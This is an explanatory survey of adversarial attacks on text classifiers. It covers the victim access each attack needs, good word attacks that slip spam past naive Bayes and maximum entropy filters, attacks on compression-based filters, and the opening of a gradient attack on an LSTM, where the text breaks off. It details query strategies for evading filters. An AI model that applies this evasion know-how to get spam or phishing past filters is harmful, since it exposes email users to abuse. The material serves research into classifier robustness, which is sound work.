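# Which adversarial attacks on text models need a neural network, and whether bag-of-words classifiers are exempt

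## What an attack on a text model needs from its victim

An adversarial attack on a text model changes an input so that the model gives a wrong answer, while a human reader still takes the text to mean the same thing. The model under attack is called the victim model. Most victims in the literature are classifiers, which put a text into one of a few classes, such as positive or negative for a film review. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020), which describes an open-source toolkit of the same name, gives an example. A sentiment classifier labeled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. After an attack called TextFooler replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier labeled the phrase negative with 100% confidence. The changed phrase is called an adversarial example.

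Attacks differ in the information they need from the victim model. Some use numbers from inside the model, others use only its responses to text they submit, and a few need neither. The difference matters most for simple classifiers, which lack some of the internal parts that many attacks use. Spam filters that did little more than count words were early victims.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* describes one run on 200 film reviews. The victim misclassified 43 of them before any attack, so the toolkit skipped those. The attack turned 128 of the other 157 into errors, a success rate of 81.5%. The victim still classified 29 of the 200 reviews correctly, so its accuracy under attack was 14.5%. The 43 original mistakes lower the victim's accuracy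 both before and under attack, but they don't count as successes for the attack.

### The victims and their internal values

A bag-of-words classifier sees only which words (or short word sequences) occur in a text and how often, not where they stand. Nearly all the common ones are linear: they add up one weight per word and compare the sum with a threshold. If $x_j$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs and $w_j$ is its weight, the score is

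$$s(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

and the text is positive when $s(x)$ is above zero. Naive Bayes, maximum entropy and logistic regression arrive at their weights in different ways, but on word features all of them take this form. An attacker who opens such a model finds a vocabulary with a number beside each word, plus the constant $b$. The weight $w_j$ is also a gradient, meaning the rate at which the output changes as an input number changes: one more occurrence of word $j$ moves the score by exactly $w_j$. A word outside the vocabulary adds nothing. The model holds no vectors for words and has no attention.

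Neural text models instead start by converting each token (a word, a piece of a word or a character) into an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers learned during training. Later layers work on these vectors.

- A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters along the text. Each filter responds to certain patterns in a window of a few neighbouring tokens, and the model typically keeps the strongest response of each filter. Inside are the embeddings, the filter responses and the gradients of the output with respect to every embedding.
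- A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads one token after another and updates a running summary, the hidden state. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is an RNN with gates that control how much of the old state survives each step. Both expose embeddings, a hidden state at every position, and gradients. Some versions have an attention layer on top, but the basic design does not.
- A transformer, the family to which BERT and today's large language models belong, recomputes the vector of each token as a weighted mixture of the vectors of other tokens. The weights in that mixture are the attention weights. They come on top of the embeddings and gradients that the older networks also have.

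Gradients are easy to compute for neural networks because training uses them. Anyone who has the model's parameters can run a text through it once forward and once backward to get the gradient of the loss (the number that measures how wrong the output is) for every token.

### Four parts of an attack

Morris and his co-authors split each attack into a goal function, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) surveys attacks that edit individual words or characters. It uses the same split because attacks that look unrelated often differ in just one part.

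The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded. For a classifier, the goal may be any wrong label or a particular one. Transformations produce candidate edits, such as a synonym or a typo. Constraints reject candidates that would change the meaning or look suspicious. The search method chooses which edits to try and in what order. Morris and colleagues broke sixteen attacks down into these parts. For the four shown here, the goal is any wrong label, though DeepWordBug can also aim for a chosen one.

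| Attack | Transformation | Constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | insert, delete, swap or replace characters | limit on edit distance | greedy, most important words first |
| PWWS | synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database | none beyond sparing stop words | greedy, most important words first |
| Genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues | nearby words in an embedding space | share of words changed, fluency, embedding distance | genetic algorithm |
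| BERT-Attack | words that BERT predicts for a blanked-out slot | sentence similarity, number of words changed | greedy, most important words first |

Very little in the middle two columns depends on the victim. WordNet gives the same synonyms whether the victim is a spam filter from 2005 or a transformer. BERT-Attack needs a copy of BERT, but the attacker supplies it. A sentence encoder that checks whether two texts still mean the same thing also runs on the attacker's machine. The goal function uses only the victim's output.

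The search is where the attacker has to find out something about this particular victim. Suppose the text is the five-word phrase about the actor and each word has ten possible replacements. That makes fifty single edits and a great many combinations, and the attacker wants to know which ones push the victim towards an error. Trying an edit and measuring the change in loss gives an exact answer, one edit at a time. The cheaper way uses the gradient. If $x$ is the numerical form of the text and $g(x)$ its form after the edit, the change in loss $l$ is roughly

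$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x} \cdot \big(g(x) - x\big)$$

so a single backward pass yields an estimate for all fifty edits. Roth and colleagues point out two assumptions in this shortcut, that the loss is nearly linear around $x$ and that the other features stay fixed while the attacker judges one of them. Neither need hold, and the method still tends to find adversarial examples. A compromise is to shortlist edits by gradient and then measure the real loss for the shortlist only.

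Many attacks first rank the words by importance, an estimate of how much each contributes to the victim's decision, and then edit from the top. The survey lists several ways to get the ranking. An attacker can take the size of the gradient at each word's embedding. Or the attacker deletes word $i$ and compares the victim's confidence in the right label $y$ before and after:

$$I(i) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without word } i)$$

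The attacker can also read the attention weights, which, according to the survey, is possible only if the victim has attention. All three methods produce a ranked list, but they require very different things of the victim. Their results may not differ much. In a benchmark by Yoo and colleagues that the survey cites, the ranking methods did about equally well, and gradients took the least computation, but the benchmark did not include attention.

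An attack usually uses its access to the victim in the search, but there are exceptions. HotFlip, an attack from 2017, uses gradients to pick the replacement word itself, so Morris and colleagues classify the gradient as part of its transformation. The survey also mentions a constraint that permits a typo only when the result is outside the victim's vocabulary, so "chair" may become "chbir" but not "chain". This constraint requires the attacker to know the victim's vocabulary, which a bag-of-words classifier also has.

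### Levels of access

*Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks into four levels by how much access they have to the victim model, and these levels still describe the field well.

An attacker has the most access in the white-box setting, where they have the model's parameters and can compute gradients. The term covers any attack that reads parameters or internal values, including one that reads only attention weights and never computes a gradient.

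At the next level of access, the attacker sees only the model's confidence scores, such as 99% positive. This and all lower levels of access are called black-box. The deletion formula above works with these scores and needs one query for the original text and one more for each word. Other searches need far more. Morris, Yoo and Qi (2020), in a companion paper on the toolkit's design, also titled *TextAttack*, ran two attacks on a BERT sentiment classifier. The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues needed an average of 1,029 predictions per text, and a particle swarm search needed 3,745. Most of these were repeats that a cache could answer (736 and 3,080), but hundreds of real queries remained. Scores can also guide attacks on large language models. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper, uses the model's probability for each answer option to direct its search.

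With labels alone the deletion formula breaks down. If the victim says "positive" with and without a given word, the attacker has learned almost nothing about that word. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, get around this by counting. They hold a small set of words fixed, disturb the rest of the text many times over, and record how often the label survives. If it nearly always survives, the fixed words are what anchors the prediction. Formally, for a set $S$ and disturbed texts $z$ that keep every word of $S$, they estimate

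$$p_S = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(f(x) = f(z))\big]$$

which is the share of disturbed texts on which the victim $f$ gives its original answer. On the review fragment "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the word "great" came out highest but fell short of the threshold. The pair "great" and "character" passed it. The attack then replaces the words it has found with near-synonyms. So a label-only attacker can recover something like an importance score by spending queries, and much of the recent work in this setting is about spending fewer. Liang and colleagues compared attacks with a budget of 100 per text.

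At the lowest level of access, the attacker sees no output from the victim. Zang and colleagues call these attacks blind. They list random character changes, distracting sentences and paraphrases, and judge most of them weak because the attacker gets no feedback. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), a later attack under even tighter limits, the attacker knows neither the victim's labels nor its training data, builds the attack on a substitute model, and gets one try. An attack built on a substitute and then used on a victim the attacker has never queried is called a transfer attack.

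Recent papers mostly use "soft-label" for attacks that use the victim's confidence scores and "hard-label" for attacks that use only its predicted labels. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) uses both terms alongside "white-box", but has no separate category for blind attacks. These terms help readers recognize uneven comparisons between attacks with different levels of access. For example, *LBA* (2026) compares a new label-only attack with TextFooler, which has access to the victim's confidence scores.

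An attacker's access to a model is separate from the model's architecture. A transformer behind a web service has gradients and attention weights, but an outsider can't read them. If the victim is a bag-of-words classifier on the attacker's own laptop, the attacker can inspect all of it, but it has no attention weights. An attack is architecture-specific if it can run only against victims with a certain component, and architecture-agnostic if it can run against any victim that accepts text and returns an answer.

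In a black-box attack, the TextAttack toolkit sends the victim model a list of strings and gets back a list of predictions, according to Morris and colleagues. The user writes a short wrapper that converts between the toolkit's format and the model's, and the toolkit needs no access to the model itself. TextAttack also includes ready-made wrappers, one of them for scikit-learn, a Python library that provides logistic regression and naive Bayes. Zang and colleagues attacked two commercial sentiment services, using scores from Microsoft's and only labels from MeaningCloud's. Their algorithm did not require information about what kind of model either company ran.

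### Two kinds of embeddings

The word "embeddings" in the description of an attack can mean two things, and only one of them limits the choice of victim.

A neural victim has its own word embeddings in its first layer. An attack that estimates how the loss would change if the vector for "perfect" moved towards the vector for "spotless" needs those vectors and the gradient at them. A classifier that stores one weight per word has no such vectors, so the attack cannot be run on it as written.

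Attackers also use their own embeddings to find synonyms. Words that appear in similar contexts have nearby vectors, so a word's neighbours are candidate synonyms. In GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, the neighbours of "fast" include "slow", and that substitution would ruin the meaning of a review. Many attacks therefore use counter-fitted vectors, which have been adjusted to pull synonyms together and push other related words apart. Liang and colleagues still took their replacements from counter-fitted vectors in 2026, and used a sentence-level embedding to pick the candidate closest to the original text. Neither step reads anything from inside the victim, so the victim could be just a list of word weights.

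An attack can search for synonyms using the same word vectors its victim was trained from, since many CNN and LSTM classifiers start their training from GloVe vectors. Even then, the search doesn't require access to the victim's internals, and it is that requirement that limits which models an attack can target. Many attacks also use their own language models and sentence encoders, so an attack can depend heavily on neural networks without needing one as its victim.

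### The usual assumption about victims

The survey by Roth and colleagues contains a short passage on this subject. They first posted the survey in March 2021, revised it until January 2024, and published the journal version (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2024) in *AI Communications*. The passage seems to be a later addition, because an earlier version goes straight from the four-part framework to the notation.

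The survey says that many attacks do not depend on the victim's architecture, but that some assume embedding layers, attention modules or gradient information. A bag-of-words classifier, its example of a simpler victim, might lack these, in which case "the attack will not work". The survey adds that such models arguably have many adversarial examples anyway, because they are basic and do worse on legitimate inputs. It says researchers therefore usually assume that the victim is a neural network.

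The passage cites no experiment, and Roth and colleagues hedge it ("might", "arguable", "usually"). As a description of habit it looks right, and the habit has lasted. The victims that Liang and colleagues list in 2026 are a CNN, an LSTM, BERT and two of its smaller relatives, and the language models Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. As an argument, though, the passage moves between three questions:

1. Can a given attack run on a bag-of-words classifier?
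2. Does a bag-of-words classifier resist the attacks that can run on it?
3. Do researchers have a reason to test one?

One can mostly tell whether an attack can run by reading its algorithm and checking which values it takes from the victim. An attack that needs attention or the victim's own embeddings can't run on a linear model on word counts, which has neither. Attacks that need gradients are less clear, because such a model does have a gradient for each word count, namely the weight. The answer may depend on whether the attack can use those gradients or needs gradients at an embedding.

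A classifier's resistance to attack has to be measured. An attack that only changes word order can run on a classifier that counts single words, but it will never change the classifier's answer. Conversely, the fact that an attention-based attack cannot run on such a classifier does not show whether a well-chosen typo would fool it. The survey's remark about lower performance does not settle the matter either, at least if one follows TextAttack in leaving out the inputs that the victim already gets wrong. A model can make many ordinary mistakes and still be hard to push off its correct answers, or the reverse. Comparisons also have to use the same constraints because, according to the survey, an attack with looser constraints will succeed more often whatever the quality of its search.

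The reason to test word-count classifiers depends on facts outside the model, such as who still relies on them and what comparing them with neural classifiers might teach about the neural ones. A classifier that is easy to fool may be the one to test if something depends on it. Elsewhere in the survey, Roth and colleagues complain that most papers' threat models do not match real attacks, and they would like to see more study of settings such as spam filtering and hate speech moderation.

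## Adding innocent words to spam: naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters

Spammers were the first to attack bag-of-words classifiers, about a decade before neural text models came under attack. In the early 2000s many email filters used naive Bayes, which estimates from past mail how strongly each word points to spam. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, reported that some spam now seemed designed to get past such filters. Spammers were trying to use fewer words associated with spam and to add more words associated with legitimate mail. Graham, a programmer who had promoted this kind of filter a year earlier, thought the tricks were failing, since his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam.

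He also argued that adding words should fail, and *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) quotes his argument in a review of the early attacks. The words that would help a spammer most are the names of the recipient's friends and terms from their work, which differ from person to person and which spammers have no way to find out. Graham-Cumming's own test from 2004 partly supported this. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the modified messages got through. He did better with feedback, sending a single user 10,000 messages, each with random words and a remote image that showed whether the message had arrived. This gave him a small set of words that could get spam past the filter. Blocking remote images was enough to stop this attack.

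### The score as a sum of word weights

In a good word attack, a spammer adds words typical of legitimate email without changing the sales pitch. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how well these attacks work, with and without feedback, against two filters. One was a naive Bayes filter, then the most popular kind, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which is the same as logistic regression when there are two classes and yes-or-no features.

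Naive Bayes treats the words of a message as independent of one another once the class is known. The odds that a message is spam are then a product of ratios, one for each feature, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid X)}{P(\text{legit}\mid X)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(X_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid \text{legit})}$$

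Each term in the sum is the weight of one feature, and it is negative for a word more common in legitimate mail. For the maximum entropy filter, the log odds are $\sum_i \lambda_i X_i$, again with one weight per feature. Naive Bayes gets each weight from the frequencies of that word alone, while maximum entropy training adjusts all the weights together to separate the two classes as well as possible. Both filters block a message if its sum exceeds a threshold.

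Suppose a spam message scores 1.8 above the threshold. The spammer leaves the words that make it look like spam unchanged and adds three words with weights of −0.7, −0.6 and −0.6. These lower the score by 1.9, to 0.1 below the threshold, so the filter lets the message through. In a naive Bayes filter, a word with a weight of −0.7 is about twice as common in legitimate mail as in spam, and such words are not unusual.

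The filter gives a word the same weight in every message, so a list of good words that works for one spam works for others too, and the spammer can put the words anywhere, such as in a block below the pitch. A human reader will notice the block but still understand the offer.

An attacker who knows the weights has an easy job, since the weights are also the gradient of the score. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) had already studied this case with a naive Bayes filter. One of its datasets, Ling-Spam, has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the filter missed 94 of the spams before any attack. When the attacker could add up to 20 words to each message, starting with those with the most negative weights, the filter missed all 481. When the attacker could only replace up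 to 20 words per message with WordNet synonyms, as in PWWS, the filter missed 408.

### Two filters trained on Hotmail messages

Lowd and Meek considered it unrealistic for an attacker to have perfect knowledge of the filter and asked how much one could do without it. They trained both filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004, which Hotmail users had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate. The test set was 10,000 messages that other users received between May 1 and May 8. The features included the words in the subject and body and many properties of the headers. Lowd and Meek kept only the features that occurred at least ten times in the training data, which left just under 290,000.

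All users shared the same filter, because no single user had labeled enough mail to train a personal one. The results are therefore a limited test of Graham's argument about filters trained on one person's mail. A shared filter can't rely as heavily on the names of one recipient's friends, and its good words are probably easier to guess.

A filter can always block more spam by also blocking more legitimate mail, so a fair comparison has to hold one of the two error rates constant. Lowd and Meek set the thresholds so that both filters wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate messages. That rate is high partly because some users had labeled their mail inconsistently. In a brief trial at 5%, the filters were more vulnerable, possibly because a stricter standard for blocking leaves the blocked spam closer to the threshold.

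They also rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. On this scale, adding a word with a weight of −0.01 lowers the score by 1% of the amount needed to get the median blocked spam through the filter, and adding any list of words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam through. The weights in the example above are too large for this scale. The most negative weight was −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter.

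At the same rate of wrongly blocked mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But its weights were also more extreme in both directions, which helps an attacker. Its average negative weight was no larger than that of naive Bayes (−0.023 against −0.024), so the danger depended on whether an attacker could find the few words with extreme negative weights among tens of thousands.

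### Guessing the good words

Lowd and Meek call an attack passive if the attacker gets no feedback from the filter and has to guess which words are good. They compared three ways of guessing.

In the dictionary attack, the spammer adds random words from an English dictionary. This made messages look more like spam, because the average dictionary word had a positive weight in both filters. Adding 132 random words moved a message one unit further into the spam region of the naive Bayes filter, and the same shift took 555 words in the maximum entropy filter. Lowd and Meek's explanation, which they credit to Graham-Cumming, is that most email was already spam and much of that spam already contained random words, so an uncommon word was more likely to be a sign of spam than of legitimate mail.

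The frequent word attack adds the most common words in ordinary English to spam. Spammers can't easily get other people's legitimate email, so Lowd and Meek took word frequencies from Reuters news articles, written and spoken British English, and posts on USENET, an early system of discussion groups. Adding these words helped only a little, because common words also turn up in spam. Depending on the source, it took between 845 and 2,110 added words to get the median spam message past the filter.

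The frequency ratio attack corrects for this by ranking words by how much more common they are in ordinary English than in spam, and spammers have plenty of spam to compare against. This ranking is close to how naive Bayes calculates its weights, so an attacker with the filter's exact training data could work out the exact weights. Even with public text as a substitute, the best list needed only 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

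This is the basis for the paper's claim that 150 words or fewer get half of the blocked spam past either filter without any feedback. The claim is true of the best list for each filter, but the best list was different for each. The Reuters list took 112 words against naive Bayes and 735 against maximum entropy, while the USENET list took 257 and 149. A spammer with no feedback wouldn't know which list to pick. The word counts are also extrapolated from the typical weight of a word on each list, and some exceed the length of the list.

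### Finding the good words with test messages

In an active attack, the spammer can send test messages and see whether the filter blocks them, for example through an email account that the filter protects. The spammer sees only the label, not the score. The usual problem with label-only attacks is that changing one word rarely changes the label. Lowd and Meek got around this by first finding a message so close to the threshold that a single word could change its label.

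Their procedure, FindWitness, starts with one legitimate message and one spam. One word at a time, it removes words from the legitimate message that don't occur in the spam, then adds words that occur only in the spam, testing the label after each change. The label has to flip along the way because the message ends up as the spam. The versions just before and after the flip differ by one word, with the first barely classified as legitimate and the second barely classified as spam.

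The First-N attack then adds each dictionary word in turn to the barely-spam message. If the filter lets the message through, the word has a negative weight and goes on the list. The search ends when the list has $n$ words. The attack doesn't distinguish between words that barely get this message past the filter and words that could offset a whole message of spam words.

The Best-N attack also compares good words, by testing them against spammy ones. The attacker finds spammy words by adding dictionary words to the barely-legitimate message and noting which of them get it blocked. Suppose the barely-spam message scores 0.01 above the threshold and the attacker adds a spammy word with a weight of 0.10. A good word with a weight of −0.05 leaves the message 0.06 above the threshold, still blocked, while one with a weight of −0.20 brings it 0.09 below and gets it through. The attacker sees only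 the two labels but can tell from them which good word is stronger. If more than $n$ good words get the message through despite the spammy word, the attacker drops the weaker ones. If fewer do, those are all among the best, and the search continues among the rest. It ends once the list is complete or ten spammy words in a row have brought no progress.

Lowd and Meek ran both attacks 100 times on each filter, using a 23,000-word dictionary. The table gives the number of added words that get half of the blocked spam past the filter, with the number of test messages in parentheses.

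| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

After test queries, 30 added words are enough against either filter, and nine are enough against maximum entropy, the more accurate of the two. Naive Bayes was somewhat easier to defeat overall without feedback, but maximum entropy was easier with it, because the queries uncovered the extreme weights that guessing had mostly missed. Even the crude First-N attack did better against maximum entropy than Best-N did against naive Bayes. For these two bag-of-words classifiers at least, the one that performed better on ordinary mail was not more resistant to attack, which counts against the link that Roth and colleagues draw between performance and resistance.

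Lowd and Meek tried to shrink the extreme weights by training a second maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words, but this filter was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes.

Whether 60,000 test messages are too many depends on how much spam the attack could deliver. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. First-N needs far fewer, and in over 60% of runs it found 100 good words with fewer than 1,000 test messages.

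### Near-minimal changes to a linear classifier

The good word attacks produce a list of words to use on many messages. A companion paper, *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), studies how few changes will get one particular message past the filter when the attacker can again see only labels. The attacker may add or remove words, and every change counts equally.

Their algorithm starts with a legitimate message and treats it as a heavily edited version of the spam. It undoes every edit that isn't needed to get past the filter, then looks for two edits it can replace with a single new one. It repeats both steps until neither reduces the number of edits. For a linear classifier with yes-or-no features, Lowd and Meek prove that the result has at most twice as many edits as the minimum needed, and that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features.

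The proof is by contradiction. If some disguise needed fewer than half as many edits as the one the algorithm found, its most effective edit would have to be worth more than the algorithm's two least effective edits combined. The algorithm would then already have replaced those two edits with that one. The attacker never has to learn the classifier's weights, which helps because deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

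On the Hotmail filters, disguising a spam message took a median of 23 changes for naive Bayes and 10 for maximum entropy. More than half the disguises were within 17% of the optimum, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. The median number of queries was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy, but fell to 25,000 and 10,000 when the attacker tried only the 1,000 most common words. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found two messages to start from, one on each side of the filter's threshold. Those made up 16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy.

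Both this algorithm and First-N can be run on any classifier architecture, but the guarantee relies on the classifier being linear. If a word's effect depended on its neighbours, the proof would fail, and a word that changed one message's classification might have no effect on the next.

### Retraining and other replies

Lowd and Meek considered several defences and found that only frequent retraining worked. Once spammers overuse a good word, a filter retrained on recent spam no longer gives it a strongly negative weight.

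To test this, they added random words from a list of 1,000 to each spam message until it got through or they had added 100 words. Against the original naive Bayes filter, the First-N list reduced the amount of blocked spam by 62.5% and the Best-N list by 87.2%. Against the maximum entropy filter, both lists reduced it by more than 99%. They then added words to the spam in 5,000 additional messages, retrained the filters with those messages, and repeated the attacks on another 5,000. The retrained filters blocked as much spam as the originals had before any attack, or slightly more, except for maximum entropy under Best-N, which blocked 0.15% less.

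These results probably overstate how well retraining works. The attacker used the same word lists before and after, and Lowd and Meek chose how heavily to weight the new messages by performance on the test data. They call the experiments preliminary and hope that filters can retrain faster than spammers find new words. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, confirmed that retraining helps but stressed that it does so only if the new attacks contain the same good words as the old ones. Dalvi and colleagues had already seen the good words change when they let attacker and filter respond to each other over many rounds. The filter learned to stop counting the current good words as evidence of legitimate mail, so the attacker dropped them. Once they had disappeared from spam, they became good words again, and the attacker went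 back to them.

Graham-Cumming's review adds that a filter's operators can stop the active attacks, but not the passive ones, by cutting off feedback. Without delivery failure notices, error messages or remote images, a spammer can't tell which test messages got through. He concluded that attacks on these filters were real but "either impractical or defeatable". He also showed that automatic retraining has its own risks. He flooded a filter that learned from its own decisions with 341,700 spam messages, each containing one random made-up word. This diluted the evidence against every real spam word, but got only 101 of 3,417 ordinary spams delivered.

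The attack also worked outside the Hotmail data. Jorgensen and colleagues added good words to half of the spam in a public collection of 36,674 messages and measured recall, the share of spam that a filter catches, at a fixed precision of 90%. With 500 added words, recall fell from 0.986 to 0.567 for logistic regression, from 0.984 to 0.500 for naive Bayes, and from 0.984 to 0.531 for a support vector machine. Naive Bayes thus scored the same as a filter that caught all the untouched spam and missed all the altered spam. Only about a tenth of the added words were among the 500 features that the filters used.

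Their defence splits each email into parts and blocks it if any part looks like spam. The best version puts spammy, neutral and innocent words into separate parts so that the innocent words can't offset the spammy ones. Its recall fell only from 0.963 to 0.927. But when the attacker knew the training data and the selected features, and added every innocent word among those features to every spam email, recall dropped to 0.743 for this version and to below 0.06 for the three ordinary filters.

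A filter can rule out good word attacks by allowing no negative weights in its sum, so that an added word can never lower the score. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applies this constraint to spam filtering and presents it as an alternative to the constant retraining that Lowd and Meek thought unavoidable. The spammer can still remove or disguise incriminating words. The filter also gives up all evidence that a message is legitimate, which can reduce recall. When Jorgensen and colleagues trained logistic regression on spammy words only, good words had no effect on it, but its recall never rose above 0.723.

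### Filters based on compression

Some researchers hoped that compression-based filters would be harder to fool. Such a filter builds one statistical model of legitimate mail and one of spam, each of which predicts the next character from the few before it. The better a model predicts a text, the more it can compress it, so the filter assigns a message to the class whose model compresses it more. The filter is neither a neural network nor a linear classifier on words. It has no fixed weight for each word, and the effect of an added word can depend on its position in the message.

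Jorgensen and colleagues tested their good words against one of these filters. It seemed fairly resistant at first on unprocessed mail, but it read only the first 2,500 bytes of each message, and the good words came at the end. When they let it read 10,000 bytes, its recall with 500 words added fell to 0.627.

In 2015 Burago and Lowd, in *Automated Attacks on Compression-Based Classifiers*, designed attacks specifically for these filters. The attacker has a sample of legitimate mail and spam similar to the filter's training data, and generates a string of characters to append to each spam. In their most efficient method, the attacker first appends sample messages to the spam and sorts the results by whether the filter lets them through. For each context $i$ of a few characters and each possible next character $j$, let $\nu^{H}_{ij}$ be the average frequency with which $j$ follows $i$ in the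 texts that pass, and $\nu^{S}_{ij}$ the same for those that the filter blocks. The attacker then generates $j$ after $i$ with probability

$$\tau_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \nu^{H}_{ij}-\nu^{S}_{ij})}{\sum_{k}\max(0,\ \nu^{H}_{ik}-\nu^{S}_{ik})}$$

and keeps adding characters until the filter accepts the message. This favours whatever distinguishes passing texts from blocked ones, rather than whatever is merely common in legitimate mail. The examples that Burago and Lowd print for a related method look like scraps of mailing-list email mixed with half-finished words.

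The filter in the experiments predicted each character from the previous three and had an error rate of about 2% on a public spam collection. The attack disguised every spam message that the filter had caught. It made the median message 8% longer and the mean message 11% longer (the paper's introduction gives 11% as the median). Appending text that only imitated legitimate mail required making the median message 70% longer. The attacker had a strong advantage because its sample included the filter's own training messages. Still, the attack used no gradients, embeddings or attention, and the filter had none of the usual parts of a neural text classifier.

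Researchers have developed successors to good word attacks, and they still test attacks on word-count classifiers. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes a "magic word" attack that first calculates which changes to a message's numerical features would fool the filter, then looks for words that produce them. These features can be TF-IDF values, which are word counts that give more weight to rarer words. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) calls logistic regression on such features a strong baseline and tests whether attacks can evade it and DistilBERT, a small transformer. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026) tests five models for detecting scam text messages, ranging from classical classifiers to transformers, against three types of attack.

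## The 2016 attack on an LSTM: gradients and the victim's word embeddings

The spam filters stored one weight per word, so an attacker who knew the weights could see which words to add. Neural text classifiers store words as vectors, and some of the early attacks on them came from methods for fooling image-recognition networks. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) adapted these methods to recurrent networks and fooled an LSTM that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. The attack is white-box, and it uses the victim's parameters, gradients and word embeddings. It is therefore a clear example of what Roth and colleagues meant when they wrote that some attacks will not work on a bag-of-words classifier.

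### From pixels to words

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers. In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker computes how the loss $c$ changes with each number in the input $x$, then moves every number by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x c(f, x, y)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the victim model, $y$ is the correct label, and sgn keeps only the plus or minus sign. The result is still an image, and if $\varepsilon$ is small, a person sees no difference.

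The LSTM looks up each word's integer in a dictionary, then replaces it with the word's embedding. The integers have no useful gradient, since there is nothing halfway between word 417 and word 418. The embeddings do have a useful gradient, but a small step from the embedding of "dull" ends at a point that matches no word, and the attacker can only submit words.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, to the nearest other token, where distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate. The closest pair is 0.030 apart and the median distance is 0.106, whereas the perturbations it studies are 0.001 to 0.002. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), perturbations changed the model's internal representations substantially, but converting the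 perturbed embeddings back to the nearest token mostly gave the original tokens.

A larger step can reach another word, but a gradient describes the network only near the starting point, so its prediction may be wrong there. Attacks on language models can have the same problem. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), the nearest real token was often too far from the optimised embedding for the attack to keep working.

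### The Jacobian of a recurrent network

Papernot and his co-authors based their text attack on the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes with each input:

$$J_f[i,j] = \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}$$

If an entry is 2, a tiny increase in input $i$ raises output $j$ by twice that amount. If the entry is negative, the output falls.

In a recurrent network, the hidden state feeds back into itself. The chain rule, which computes the derivative of a long calculation from the derivatives of its steps, can't deal with a loop directly. The solution is to unfold the network, writing out one copy of it for each word. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, $h_t = \phi(w h_{t-1} + v x_t)$, where $\phi$ is a smooth function and $w$ and $v$ are weights. For a text of three words, the final state is

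$$h_3 = \phi\big(w\,\phi(w\,\phi(w h_0 + v x_1) + v x_2) + v x_3\big)$$

The loop is gone, and the chain rule gives the effect of the first word on the final state:

$$\frac{\partial h_3}{\partial x_1} = \phi'(a_3)\,w \cdot \phi'(a_2)\,w \cdot \phi'(a_1)\,v$$

where $a_t$ is the number inside $\phi$ at step $t$. The attacker gets all of these numbers by running the text through the network once. Unfolding was already decades old in 2016, and the usual way to train recurrent networks relies on it. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the weights, while the attack uses those with respect to the inputs.

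The factors $\phi'(a_2)$ and $\phi'(a_3)$ depend on the other words in the text, so the same word can affect the output strongly in one review and weakly in another. In the spam filters, a word had the same weight in every message.

The LSTM represents each word as a vector of 128 numbers, so each entry of the Jacobian is also a vector of 128 numbers. The attack needs the entries for only one output because, with two classes, lowering the probability of the predicted class raises the probability of the other.

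Papernot and colleagues also tried the Jacobian on a small network that turned one sequence of numbers into another. They could change two chosen output values by making large changes to two input values. The inputs could take any value, so they didn't have to find a word close to the values they wanted. They showed one example and left a quantitative test to future work.

### Choosing a dictionary word

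The attack on reviews gets around the gaps between words by using the Jacobian only as a direction. It works as follows:

1. Pick a word in the review.
2. Take the signs of the Jacobian for that word and the predicted class, which gives 128 pluses and minuses.
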